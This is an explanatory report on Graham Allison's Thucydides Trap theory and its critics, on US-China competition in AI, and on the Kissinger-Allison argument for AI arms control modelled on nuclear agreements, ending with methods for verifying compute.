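# Graham Allison on AI arms control and US-China rivalry over AI

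## Who Graham Allison is and what he means by the Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison is an American political scientist at Harvard who studies nuclear strategy and relations between the United States and China. Since 2023 he has argued that the two countries will keep competing for leadership in artificial intelligence but must still agree on limits to its most dangerous uses, much as Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. His argument builds on his older theory of what he calls the Thucydides Trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one.

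Allison made his name with *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The book explains the same events three times, treating each government first as a single rational actor, then as a set of organisations following routines, and then as a group of officials bargaining with one another. It has sold more than 500,000 copies, according to the World Economic Forum's speaker profile, *Graham Allison*. Allison was the founding dean of Harvard's Kennedy School and directed the Belfer Center, Harvard's institute for science and international affairs, until 2017. He also advised the secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan and was an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton. He first wrote about the Thucydides Trap in the Financial Times in August 2012,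 according to China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, and later devoted a book to it, *Destined for War* (2017).

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023), secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, prepared the American opening to China and negotiated the first agreements limiting Soviet and American nuclear arms. He began writing about AI in 2018. In the last months of his life, he and Allison, his former student and self-described acolyte, wrote "The Path to AI Arms Control" for Foreign Affairs.

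### How the trap works

The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war between them inevitable. Allison's book describes a "natural, inevitable discombobulation" when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He writes that the strain makes a violent clash "the rule, not the exception", whatever the two sides intend. Wan (2026) quotes both phrases in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*.

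Allison explained the mechanism again in June 2026 at a session in Dalian, China, transcribed by the World Economic Forum. Power shifts quickly from one country to the other. Under that strain, the two sides misread each other and miscalculate more often. Then an incident or accident that they could ordinarily have managed sets off a spiral of responses that ends in a war nobody wanted. The incident can be trivial, and the process doesn't require an aggressor.

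Allison's usual example is 1914, and the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* gives figures for Germany's rise. Between 1860 and 1913 Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 to 14.8 percent, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. Germany made half as much steel as Britain before unification and twice as much by 1914. The misreading concerned the German fleet, which Admiral Tirpitz set out to build in the 1890s to win Britain's respect. By 1902 the First Lord of the Admiralty was convinced it was meant for a war with Britain. Britain outbuilt Germany and drew closer to France and Russia, which Germans took for encirclement.

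In June 1914, a gunman in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to support Austria, its only ally, against Serbia, and within five weeks most of Europe was at war. Allison told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that the British king and the German Kaiser were cousins and that neither country wanted the war, according to *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (Xu, 2026). He suggests that Taiwan could set off a similar war today.

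The rivalry between a ruling Britain and a rising Germany does not describe the fear that started the First World War. Berlin backed Austria largely out of fear of Russia, whose army was on course to outnumber Germany's three to one by 1917, and whose new railways would let it mobilise in two weeks when the German war plan assumed six. Britain came in once Germany threatened to crush France. In Jackson's *Is War with China Coming?*, a roundtable of book reviews, Rosemary Foot of Oxford complains that Allison's attention to Britain and Germany crowds this out. The Belfer Center's researchers do count Germany and Russia as a second Thucydidean rivalry, so the theory can accommodate her point. But in that pair Germany was the established power, and it attacked before Russia could grow stronger.

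### The sixteen cases

Allison's best-known finding is that twelve of sixteen such rivalries in the past five hundred years ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains how his team identified the sixteen. The researchers began with broad histories of Europe and the world and with two surveys by the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. They noted every case in which these writers saw a major rising power competing with a major ruling one, then checked each against the leading specialist accounts. Where historians disagreed, the team relied on *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They defined war as a military conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. The team found that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard dataset met the theory's criteria.

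The four rivalries that stayed peaceful matter most to Allison's later argument about AI, because he looks to them for ways out:

- Portugal and Spain nearly fought over the New World in the 1490s. Neither could easily afford a war, and both feared the pope, who could excommunicate a king. They divided their claims by treaty in 1494.
- Britain gave way to the United States around 1900, over borders, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal, because it had more dangerous rivals closer to home.
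- The United States and the Soviet Union fought through proxies from the 1940s to the 1980s, and never directly.
- Germany, after reunifying in 1990, tied its economy into Europe's and chose not to build armed forces to match its wealth.

Historians give several reasons why the Cold War never became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and most put the fear of nuclear destruction first. Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The Belfer Center's account adds that the two governments came to accept constraints on how they competed. This is generally called arms control, which means tacit or explicit limits that rivals accept on weapons or on their testing, spread or use. The SALT agreements of 1972 were an early example.

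A related set of treaties, inspections and alliance guarantees, known as the nonproliferation regime, keeps most other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. As evidence that it works, Allison said at Davos that only nine states have nuclear arsenals eighty years after the first bomb, although many more could build them. He traces the regime to the fear both superpowers felt during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he thinks it is now at risk of collapse.

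### Rivals who need each other

At Dalian, Allison gave structure, meaning the shift in power and the suspicion it breeds, a weight of about 75 percent, and leaders' choices the remaining 25 percent. These weights are his judgement of how much leaders can affect the outcome, and they don't come from a calculation. Twelve of his sixteen historical cases ended in war, which is also 75 percent, but the match is a coincidence because that figure is a count of outcomes.

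He also told the Dalian audience that the trap is only half of the problem, because each country also needs some cooperation from its rival to survive. He gave three reasons: a full-scale nuclear war could leave no Americans or Chinese alive, both countries put their greenhouse gases into the same atmosphere, and their economies and finances are so entangled that each could wreck the other's along with its own. Kissinger in his last years kept asking for a "new strategic concept" that could combine fierce rivalry with necessary cooperation, and Allison has continued the search. He was already describing China as both a strategic rival and a partner in ChinaFile's *Graham Allison on Avoiding the Thucydides Trap* (2019), where he recommended John F. Kennedy's idea of a world "safe for diversity", in which different political systems compete and coexist.

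In 2025, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China tightened its control over rare earth magnets, which are used in cars and weapons. According to Allison, Ford and the makers of the F-35 fighter warned that they would have to close production lines within a month. The two countries then reached a truce. At Davos in January 2026, Allison called the result "mutual deterrence". He said both sides now know they can seriously harm each other, which makes their relationship steadier. He added that this was not desirable, since it depends on each side threatening the other with something horrible.

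The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a country can eventually escape the economic threat by stockpiling magnets or opening new mines, and nobody has found a comparable way to escape the threat of a nuclear arsenal. The two countries' leverage comes from a few goods that are hard to replace, not from the volume of their trade. Allison himself said at Dalian that if they stopped trading with each other entirely, world trade would fall by only about 2 percent. Foot makes a stronger case for economic restraint than Allison does. Firms now build products across many borders, so a country at war would lose parts, brands and distribution channels as well as export markets.

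### What critics say about the cases

Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, has criticized Allison's count most extensively. In a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, he named wars that Allison leaves out, including Prussia's with Austria in 1866 and the Spanish-American War. He also named peaceful transitions that Allison leaves out. Allison includes Germany's overtaking of Britain and France since the 1990s, but not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan in roughly the same years, nor Japan's overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Foot would add Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, which alarmed Americans at the time and ended in closer defence cooperation.

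How much this weakens Allison's figure depends on how one groups the added cases. If each pair of countries is counted separately, Chan's overtakings add seven peaceful cases. Together with the two missing wars, they lower the share ending in war from 75 to 56 percent (14 of 25). If the overtakings are grouped by rising power, as Allison groups Britain and France against Germany, they add only two cases, and the share is 70 percent (14 of 20). War is common under either count, but the share varies too much with the grouping to be used as the probability of war.

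Allison's team wrote that selection bias was not a concern because it was collecting "the entire universe of cases" rather than a sample. That holds only if a clear rule determines which cases belong. The team concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power, and a replication study at New York University points out that the project never formally defines "rising" and "ruling". Inclusion depended instead on which rivalries historians had paid attention to, and they are more likely to have written about one that ended in a great war than one that faded.

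In "Seven Straw Men", an appendix to the book, Allison responds to the complaint that sixteen cases are too few. "Agreed," he writes, explaining that he is exploring a phenomenon and does not mean "to propose iron laws". In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania quotes this reply alongside a line from Allison's essay in The Atlantic: "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not." Hanania has a point, because Allison cannot set aside statistical objections to his cases and still use them to estimate the likelihood of war.

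Other critics doubt that shifts in power cause the wars. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, asks how a change in the balance of power between two states affects the particular people who decide on war, and finds no answer in Allison. The omission is surprising because Allison's own *Essence of Decision* is about how governments make such decisions. Wan, a professor at George Mason University, thinks alliances explain the same record better, because they draw great powers into their allies' quarrels. By his count, nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, against three of the six without. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so Wan's sixteen cases are little better as evidence than Allison's. Wan also warns against treating the rate of war across many cases as the probability of one particular war, a caution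 that applies to either explanation.

In a roundtable by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), Jack Levy, whose survey helped Allison's team choose its cases, called Chan's 2020 book on the trap the most thorough critique of Allison to date. He also said the trap has influenced scholars less than power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski founded in the 1950s. But Levy does not think Chan has refuted the basic idea. A power shift could considerably raise the odds of war even though some wars happen without one and some shifts happen peacefully. Allison took no part in the roundtable and has no known reply to Chan or Wan.

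Critics also dispute Allison's reading of Thucydides. *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a review published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, objected that Allison had built a theory on one sentence of a long history. In *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”*, a case study for the US National War College, Misenheimer (2019) examined what Thucydides wrote about the causes of the war and concluded that he does not support the claim of inevitability, since going to war always involves a choice. Allison mostly agrees that war is a choice. His book ends by stressing that the Athenians could have chosen otherwise, and the Belfer Center's summary gives the book's purpose as "not to predict the future but to prevent it".

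### Xi Jinping, Gao Zhikai and the nuclear objection

The phrase has been more popular with politicians than with professors. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Xi Jinping asked him whether their countries could overcome the trap, according to *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (de Guzman, 2026). Allison was delighted, and said at Dalian that leaders have to start from a clear diagnosis. Xi used the phrase again on 19 November 2026 at a meeting with the American and Russian leaders in Shenzhen, saying that the trap is not fate and that everything depends on what the major powers choose.

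The next day the Chinese news site ifeng published an interview with Gao Zhikai (2026), a professor at Soochow University and vice-president of a Beijing think tank. Gao thinks the phrase should not be applied to China and the United States at all. He argues that every war in Allison's book was conventional, and that conclusions from such wars do not carry over to two nuclear powers. He wants Allison to admit this publicly. He also thinks the theory is dangerous, because American officials who believe that war is coming may decide to fight while they are still ahead. He instead predicts an "inevitable peace", provided that China is strong, its army is unbeatable and Washington knows both.

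No direct reply from Allison to the interview had appeared by early December. According to Gao, Allison was asked at Davos that year how he reconciled a destined war with Washington's new acceptance of China as an equal. He answered that the two could coexist, acknowledged the importance of nuclear weapons, and said the Thucydidean logic still held.

Allison's own cases partly support Gao. Of the fourteen rivalries that began before nuclear weapons existed, twelve ended in war. Neither of the two later rivalries did, and one of them, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was between two nuclear powers. So Allison has not ignored the nuclear case, but all the wars behind his 75 percent figure came from rivalries that began before nuclear weapons. "Inevitable" is still too strong a word for the peace since then. The United States and the Soviet Union narrowly avoided war in the Cuban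 Missile Crisis, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

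## Why Allison expects both countries to keep competing in AI

Allison warned about Chinese AI several years before he wrote about controlling it. In August 2020, he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*. The National Interest had printed nearly the same text in 2019 as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, without identifying Schmidt as Allison's collaborator. They wrote that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military AI, and that the United States could and must win.

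### The warnings of 2020 and 2021

The essay compares the two countries on product sales, financial markets, papers and patents, international competitions, talent, and national conditions such as regulation and attitudes to privacy. Tencent's WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek had almost twice as many users as Apple's Siri. China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, and was graduating 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. The main American strength was top talent, since half of the leading AI researchers worked for American companies, which could recruit from the whole world.

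Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. They said this depended on whether the 2020s were a decade of applying known methods to huge amounts of data, which would favor China, or of breakthroughs comparable to deep learning, which would favor the United States.

*The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), a longer survey of six technologies published that December, repeated most of the AI measures with newer figures. China had overtaken the United States in total citations of AI papers in 2020, and the Allen Institute for AI projected that China would lead in the most-cited 1 percent by 2025. But some of the new figures were better for the United States than the old ones, which Allison's team did not point out. Half of the top ten AI start-ups were Chinese in the 2020 essay,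 compared with three of the ten most valuable in the 2021 survey. The number of Chinese firms among the world's twenty most valuable internet companies had fallen from nine to seven.

The two papers also rely heavily on Schmidt. Allison's team credited the phrase "full-spectrum peer competitor" to him, citing the essay Allison had written with him. Schmidt also reviewed the 2021 paper before publication, and the paper quotes a similar warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he had chaired.

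Neither paper measured how capable each country's best models were, and mobile payments and face recognition are weak evidence of that. Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power", a judgement that looks mistaken in hindsight. By 2023 Allison counted computing capacity among the things that made a country an AI superpower.

### "Never in history"

The 2020 essay gives reasons why neither government would stop. The Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to govern 1.4 billion people and avoid collapsing as the Soviet Union did. After a program from the AI company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Xi Jinping responded by setting targets meant to make China dominant in AI by 2030. Both countries also have military reasons to continue. Software can observe, decide and act many times faster than a fighter pilot, so an air force without it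 will lose. The leader in AI will also be the first to learn which existing weapons have become obsolete. Britain did not learn this about surface fleets until a German submarine sank three of its cruisers one morning in 1914.

Kissinger and Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that a great power has "never in history" forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival and security. They added that even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to protect them.

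Kissinger and Allison use the rule to dismiss three proposals made that spring. Elon Musk had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which Kissinger and Allison describe as abolishing AI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods, wanted a global body to govern the technology. Kissinger and Allison argue that all three repeat ideas that failed in the nuclear era, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. As precedent, they cite the American plan of 1946 to hand all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected.

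Kissinger had taken part in what looks like an exception to that "never". In November 1969, after a review he oversaw as national security adviser, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ended the American programme to develop them and ordered the stockpile destroyed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

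Kissinger and Allison do not discuss this case. They could reply that the United States did not fear for its survival in 1969, since its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and its officials doubted that biological weapons were of much use in battle. The rule would then still hold, but more narrowly, because a great power could give up a technology if something else protected it. Nuclear weapons are only a partial substitute for AI. They would still deter an invasion planned with better software, but they are of little use against cyberattacks or a rival whose economy is growing much faster.

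The Soviet programme supports Allison's distrust of promises that nobody can check. Still, the United States kept its promise for two decades while the Soviet Union cheated, and it continued defensive research and suffered no evident harm. Allison favours limits on how AI is used, and a ban on particular uses would resemble this case more closely than a halt to AI development would.

### Whether a mutual pause would cost sovereignty

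Among the rejected plans, the objection about sovereignty applies to a world authority that could give orders to the United States and China, but not obviously to a pause that both governments negotiated, verified and could leave.

In Kissinger and Allison's own examples, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their weapons without surrendering sovereignty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited their missile defences. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they agreed to eliminate an entire class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. The United States later withdrew from both treaties, in 2002 and 2019, as their terms allowed. Kissinger and Allison also disagree with Marcus less than it sounds, because they too want an international agency, comparable to the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

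Musk's pause letter asked companies to stop voluntarily and governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. A government that restricts its own companies is using its sovereignty. It risks falling behind a rival that carries on, which is a good objection to one country pausing alone but a weak one if both pause.

Compliance with a mutual pause on AI would be harder to check than compliance with limits on missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, whereas Kissinger and Allison describe the deployment of AI as "difficult to observe". A treaty would also have to cover a technology that is far more useful in civilian life than missiles are. These serious difficulties concern the terms of an agreement and whether anyone can enforce it, but they don't show that great powers never accept one.

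### Staying ahead without nationalising the companies

Allison wrote the essay *The National Insecurity of AI* in 2024 after a workshop of the Aspen Strategy Group, which brings together former officials and business leaders. He reported that the American national security community was "virtually unanimous" that the United States must remain the leader in AI, and he took it as obvious that Xi wanted the same for China. He concluded that the two countries were competing for supremacy, "whatever that means".

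Some of the people most alarmed about AI proposed that the government nationalise the leading companies and make their scientists work for it. Allison called this "sheer fantasy". Americans trusted their government after the Second World War but no longer do. Politicians need money from wealthy people and companies, so they have to consider those donors' interests. Unless there was a major catastrophe, he expected Washington to be no more successful at limiting AI over the following decade than it had been with social media.

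This pessimism is a problem for his own plan. If Washington cannot restrain American companies, it has little to offer Beijing in return for Chinese restraint. The government could regulate AI companies without owning them, as it does makers of aircraft and medicines. But Allison's reasons for ruling out nationalisation, distrust of government and the influence of money, also count against strict regulation.

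### The American lead in late 2026

In October 2023, Schmidt said that the United States was leading in AI, but in November 2024, at a Harvard forum that Allison moderated, he said it was falling behind, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. He explained that Chinese companies had assembled enough chips despite American export controls, and that China had more electricity and larger subsidies.

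Allison moderated another forum at Harvard on 5 October 2026. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

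Most measurements compare closed American models with Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They give a range of about three to eight months:

- CAISI (2026), a testing centre of the US government, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, from cybersecurity to mathematics. The model performed about as well as an American one released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only two months behind.
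- Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index of general capability.
- In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October it was six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
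- Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, as Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from a general index. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

Models only months apart can differ greatly in what they can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Some scores, however, make China look closer than any of these estimates do. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that when K3.1 Pro appeared in October, only one American model beat it on another widely used index. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

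Allison and Schmidt were right in the first half of their forecast, that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years. The second half has not come true so far, since China's best models have not passed those of the United States in capability sixteen months after the five years ended. Schmidt's claim of November 2024 also looks wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors two months later, was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure.

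Allison and Schmidt's condition explains the result better than their forecast does. The decade did bring a breakthrough in large language models, whose progress has depended on computing power. Sullivan credited the American lead mainly to chips. He said China makes about 4 percent as many as the American company Nvidia, although smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. These figures are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

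By Sullivan's estimate, American companies would have lost roughly their whole lead if they alone had observed the six-month pause. A pause by both countries would preserve that lead, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Sullivan told the forum he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", though he expected the two governments to negotiate eventually.

### Whether it is a race

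Some specialists doubt that the two countries are running the same race. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, discussed what it would mean to beat China in AI. According to the summary of *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings discussion between Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, the race framework "flattens and oversimplifies" the two countries' goals and strategies. Private investment drives American AI, while state planning drives Chinese AI and pushes it towards full self-reliance in chips.

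The behavior of the two countries' companies gives this some support. American companies put most of their effort into the most capable models and keep the weights private. Chinese companies give strong models away, and Bajraktari compared this with how China came to dominate solar panels and drones by selling them cheaply around the world. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A country could be months behind in capability and still supply most of the world's AI.

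If the critics are right, a bargain would be easier to reach than Allison suggests. China would give up less by accepting a limit on the most advanced models if it mainly wants AI in its factories and export markets, and Washington could offer something China values more, such as access to chips. Supporters of American leadership would also need to explain more clearly what the lead is for. But Allison's rule requires only that each country fear what the other might do with the technology, even if their goals differ, and both have reason to fear cyberattacks and AI-guided weapons.

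The dispute then depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. Schmidt argued at the 2024 forum that AI systems able to do scientific research would give the first country to build them a "very, very profound advantage", so that a small lead could grow into a large one. If so, each government has a strong reason to race, whatever its other goals. The released models do not yet show such a runaway lead. China is about eight months behind on CAISI's trend lines, and most later estimates of the gap are shorter.

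## What Kissinger and Allison take from nuclear arms control, and where AI differs

Kissinger and Allison base their case for limiting AI on how the United States and the Soviet Union came to limit nuclear weapons. *The Path to AI Arms Control* begins this history with a failed attempt to put the bomb under international control. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed sharing the atomic monopoly with Britain and the Soviet Union so the three powers could jointly stop the bomb from spreading. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, turned this into a plan for an international authority that would own every atomic weapon. The financier Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it.

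Kissinger and Allison do not explain why the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, wanted the United States to keep its bombs until an inspection system was working, while his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, wanted it to destroy them first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans were still armed. China could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that froze the present American lead.

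The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the arms race followed. The two countries built hydrogen bombs, missiles that could cross the world in 30 minutes, and missile defences. At the peak they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. (Allison's 2024 essay for the Aspen Strategy Group says more than 50,000 each, which is too high. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 and the Soviet one at about 40,000.) In 1962 American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Both governments looked for a way out of this condition, known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), and eventually accepted that there was none.

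The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits gradually, sometimes while each was still trying to get ahead. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, which protected their own citizens from fallout. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and limits on missile defences and missile launchers in 1972. They did not sign a treaty that reduced their long-range arsenals until 1991.

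### What the enemies agreed on

Kissinger and Allison call the subjects on which the American and Soviet governments could agree "islands of shared interests". Two of these were keeping other countries from getting the bomb and preventing unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead from working until someone enters the right code. Allison points out in the Aspen essay that Washington wanted Moscow to have equivalent locks, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that destroyed America.

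The locks were unusually easy to share because they made a warhead safer without making it more destructive. The nearest equivalent in AI is protecting a powerful model from theft by criminals or terrorists. But better security at a Chinese company would also keep out American spies, so Washington has less reason to help.

The two governments also wanted to avoid an accidental war. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and after the Cuban Missile Crisis they set up a hotline. According to Xu, Allison told the Davos audience in January 2026 that Washington and Beijing need similar private channels. The limits on missile defences addressed what strategists call crisis instability. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. Knowing this, the enemy would have a reason to launch early. Limiting defences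 made it safer for each side to wait.

### Why two owners oppose a third

The Aspen essay explains why the superpowers cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons by ranking what each wanted. Each most wanted to be the only country with the bomb, then one of two, then one of a few. Once both had the bomb, neither could become the only owner, because neither could disarm the other without being destroyed. However much they hated each other, both preferred two owners to several, because a third country's bomb would make them both worse off.

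The ranking leaves out how each superpower viewed nuclear weapons held by its own allies, and both were tempted to help their allies build them. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959, and the United States began sharing weapon designs with Britain in 1958. Each could restrain its own allies but not its rival's, so it gained most from restraint if the other side did the same. Before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, Washington dropped a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow saw as a way for West Germany to get the bomb.

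China's behaviour in AI doesn't fit the ranking well. A country that wanted to remain one of two owners would not let its companies give away their best models, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only months behind the best American models. This makes commercial sense, since a foreign company that uses a Chinese model is a customer and not a threat. The ranking also changes for the weaker of two owners, because spreading the technology reduces what the leader gains from its lead. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say they think China releases its models partly to damage American companies. They note that Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek released R1. The fall shows that a release can do such damage, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing intended it.

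Allison's logic works better for particular dangerous capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) proposes that the United States and China use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos. When Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos in April 2026, the model had already found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Criminals with such a model could attack banks in either country, so both governments have a reason to keep it from them.

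Anthropic expected others, including makers of open-weight models, to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because each new owner must obtain the uranium or plutonium and build the bomb itself. A published AI model can spread faster because anyone can copy it, and it cannot be recalled. A nonproliferation agreement for AI could therefore delay the spread of a capability, perhaps for long enough to repair the software it threatens, but could not limit it to two owners for long.

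### "80, 80 and 9"

Allison uses three numbers to sum up what nuclear-age statesmen achieved. He gave them in a July 2025 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Harvard’s Graham Allison on the second Trump administration* (Mecklin, 2025): almost 80 years since the last war between great powers, almost 80 years since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war, and only nine countries with nuclear arsenals. President Kennedy had expected 25 or 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, and Allison thinks about 90 countries could build the bomb if they wanted to.

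He developed the warning that goes with the numbers in a Foreign Affairs article that November, *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025). It names five developments that could end the peace:

- Few people alive remember a war between great powers, and many can't imagine one.
- China is challenging the United States, while Russia has shown that it will go to war to recover lost influence.
- The American share of the world economy has fallen from half in 1945 to a seventh.
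- Long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drew American resources away from more serious threats.
- Political division in the United States makes it hard for any government to keep to one foreign policy.

Nonproliferation is fragile too. *The End of the Longest Peace?* cites a 2025 poll in which three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation also lost support in 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired on 5 February without a replacement and a conference to review the Nonproliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

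Allison acknowledges that luck played a part in these numbers, so it is uncertain how much evidence they provide about arms control. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and one in two. In 2022 the CIA thought a Russian nuclear strike was as likely as not if Ukraine was about to overrun retreating Russian troops. (The Aspen essay gives these odds without the condition.) Eighty years without nuclear war could be the result of good statecraft, but also of good luck despite poor odds. The fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons is better evidence, because it reflects decisions by dozens of governments over decades rather than the outcome of a few crises.

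### Three differences

Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were "at least as significant as the similarities". A year later, Allison went further and called the differences "more salient".

Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons and employed the people who understood them, but private companies lead in AI. These companies decide which models to train and which risks to accept, and as they compete with one another they will give too little weight to the national interest. Anthropic, for example, chose the fifty or so organisations that would get early access to Mythos, a powerful offensive tool. In the nuclear age, a president would have made that decision.

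AI is also harder to monitor because it is digital. Warheads and missiles are physical objects, and "where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged". Advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly see how anyone uses the results.

The last difference is that AI may leave less time to negotiate. The atmospheric test ban came 18 years after the first bomb, and the first limits on launchers came after 27. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years. But agreements can come quickly once leaders want them. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in under two weeks, building on five years of failed talks and technical study.

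Nuclear weapons and AI differ in too many ways for the comparison to supply a design for an AI treaty. In the Aspen essay, Allison uses it more modestly, to argue for starting talks with China. He thinks nobody knows how likely the worst AI risks are or what to do about them, and he observes that the experts of 1945 to 1955 were just as confused. Stimson, for example, was one of the toughest statesmen of his time, yet he wanted to share the bomb with Stalin. Some strategists call talks with China a fool's errand. Allison replies that Washington and Moscow began talking while they were equally unsure. His argument for starting talks is reasonable, but it gives little indication of whether they will succeed.

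### Whether inspectors could count AI

Specialists in verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, would dispute part of the second difference. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Even if inspectors can't see an idea, they can look for this computing power, usually called compute.

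Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what a country does with its compute. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips: one records the data passing between chips, and the other records physical signs such as the power they draw. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could start using these three soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods need much more development before they could stop a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that such a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

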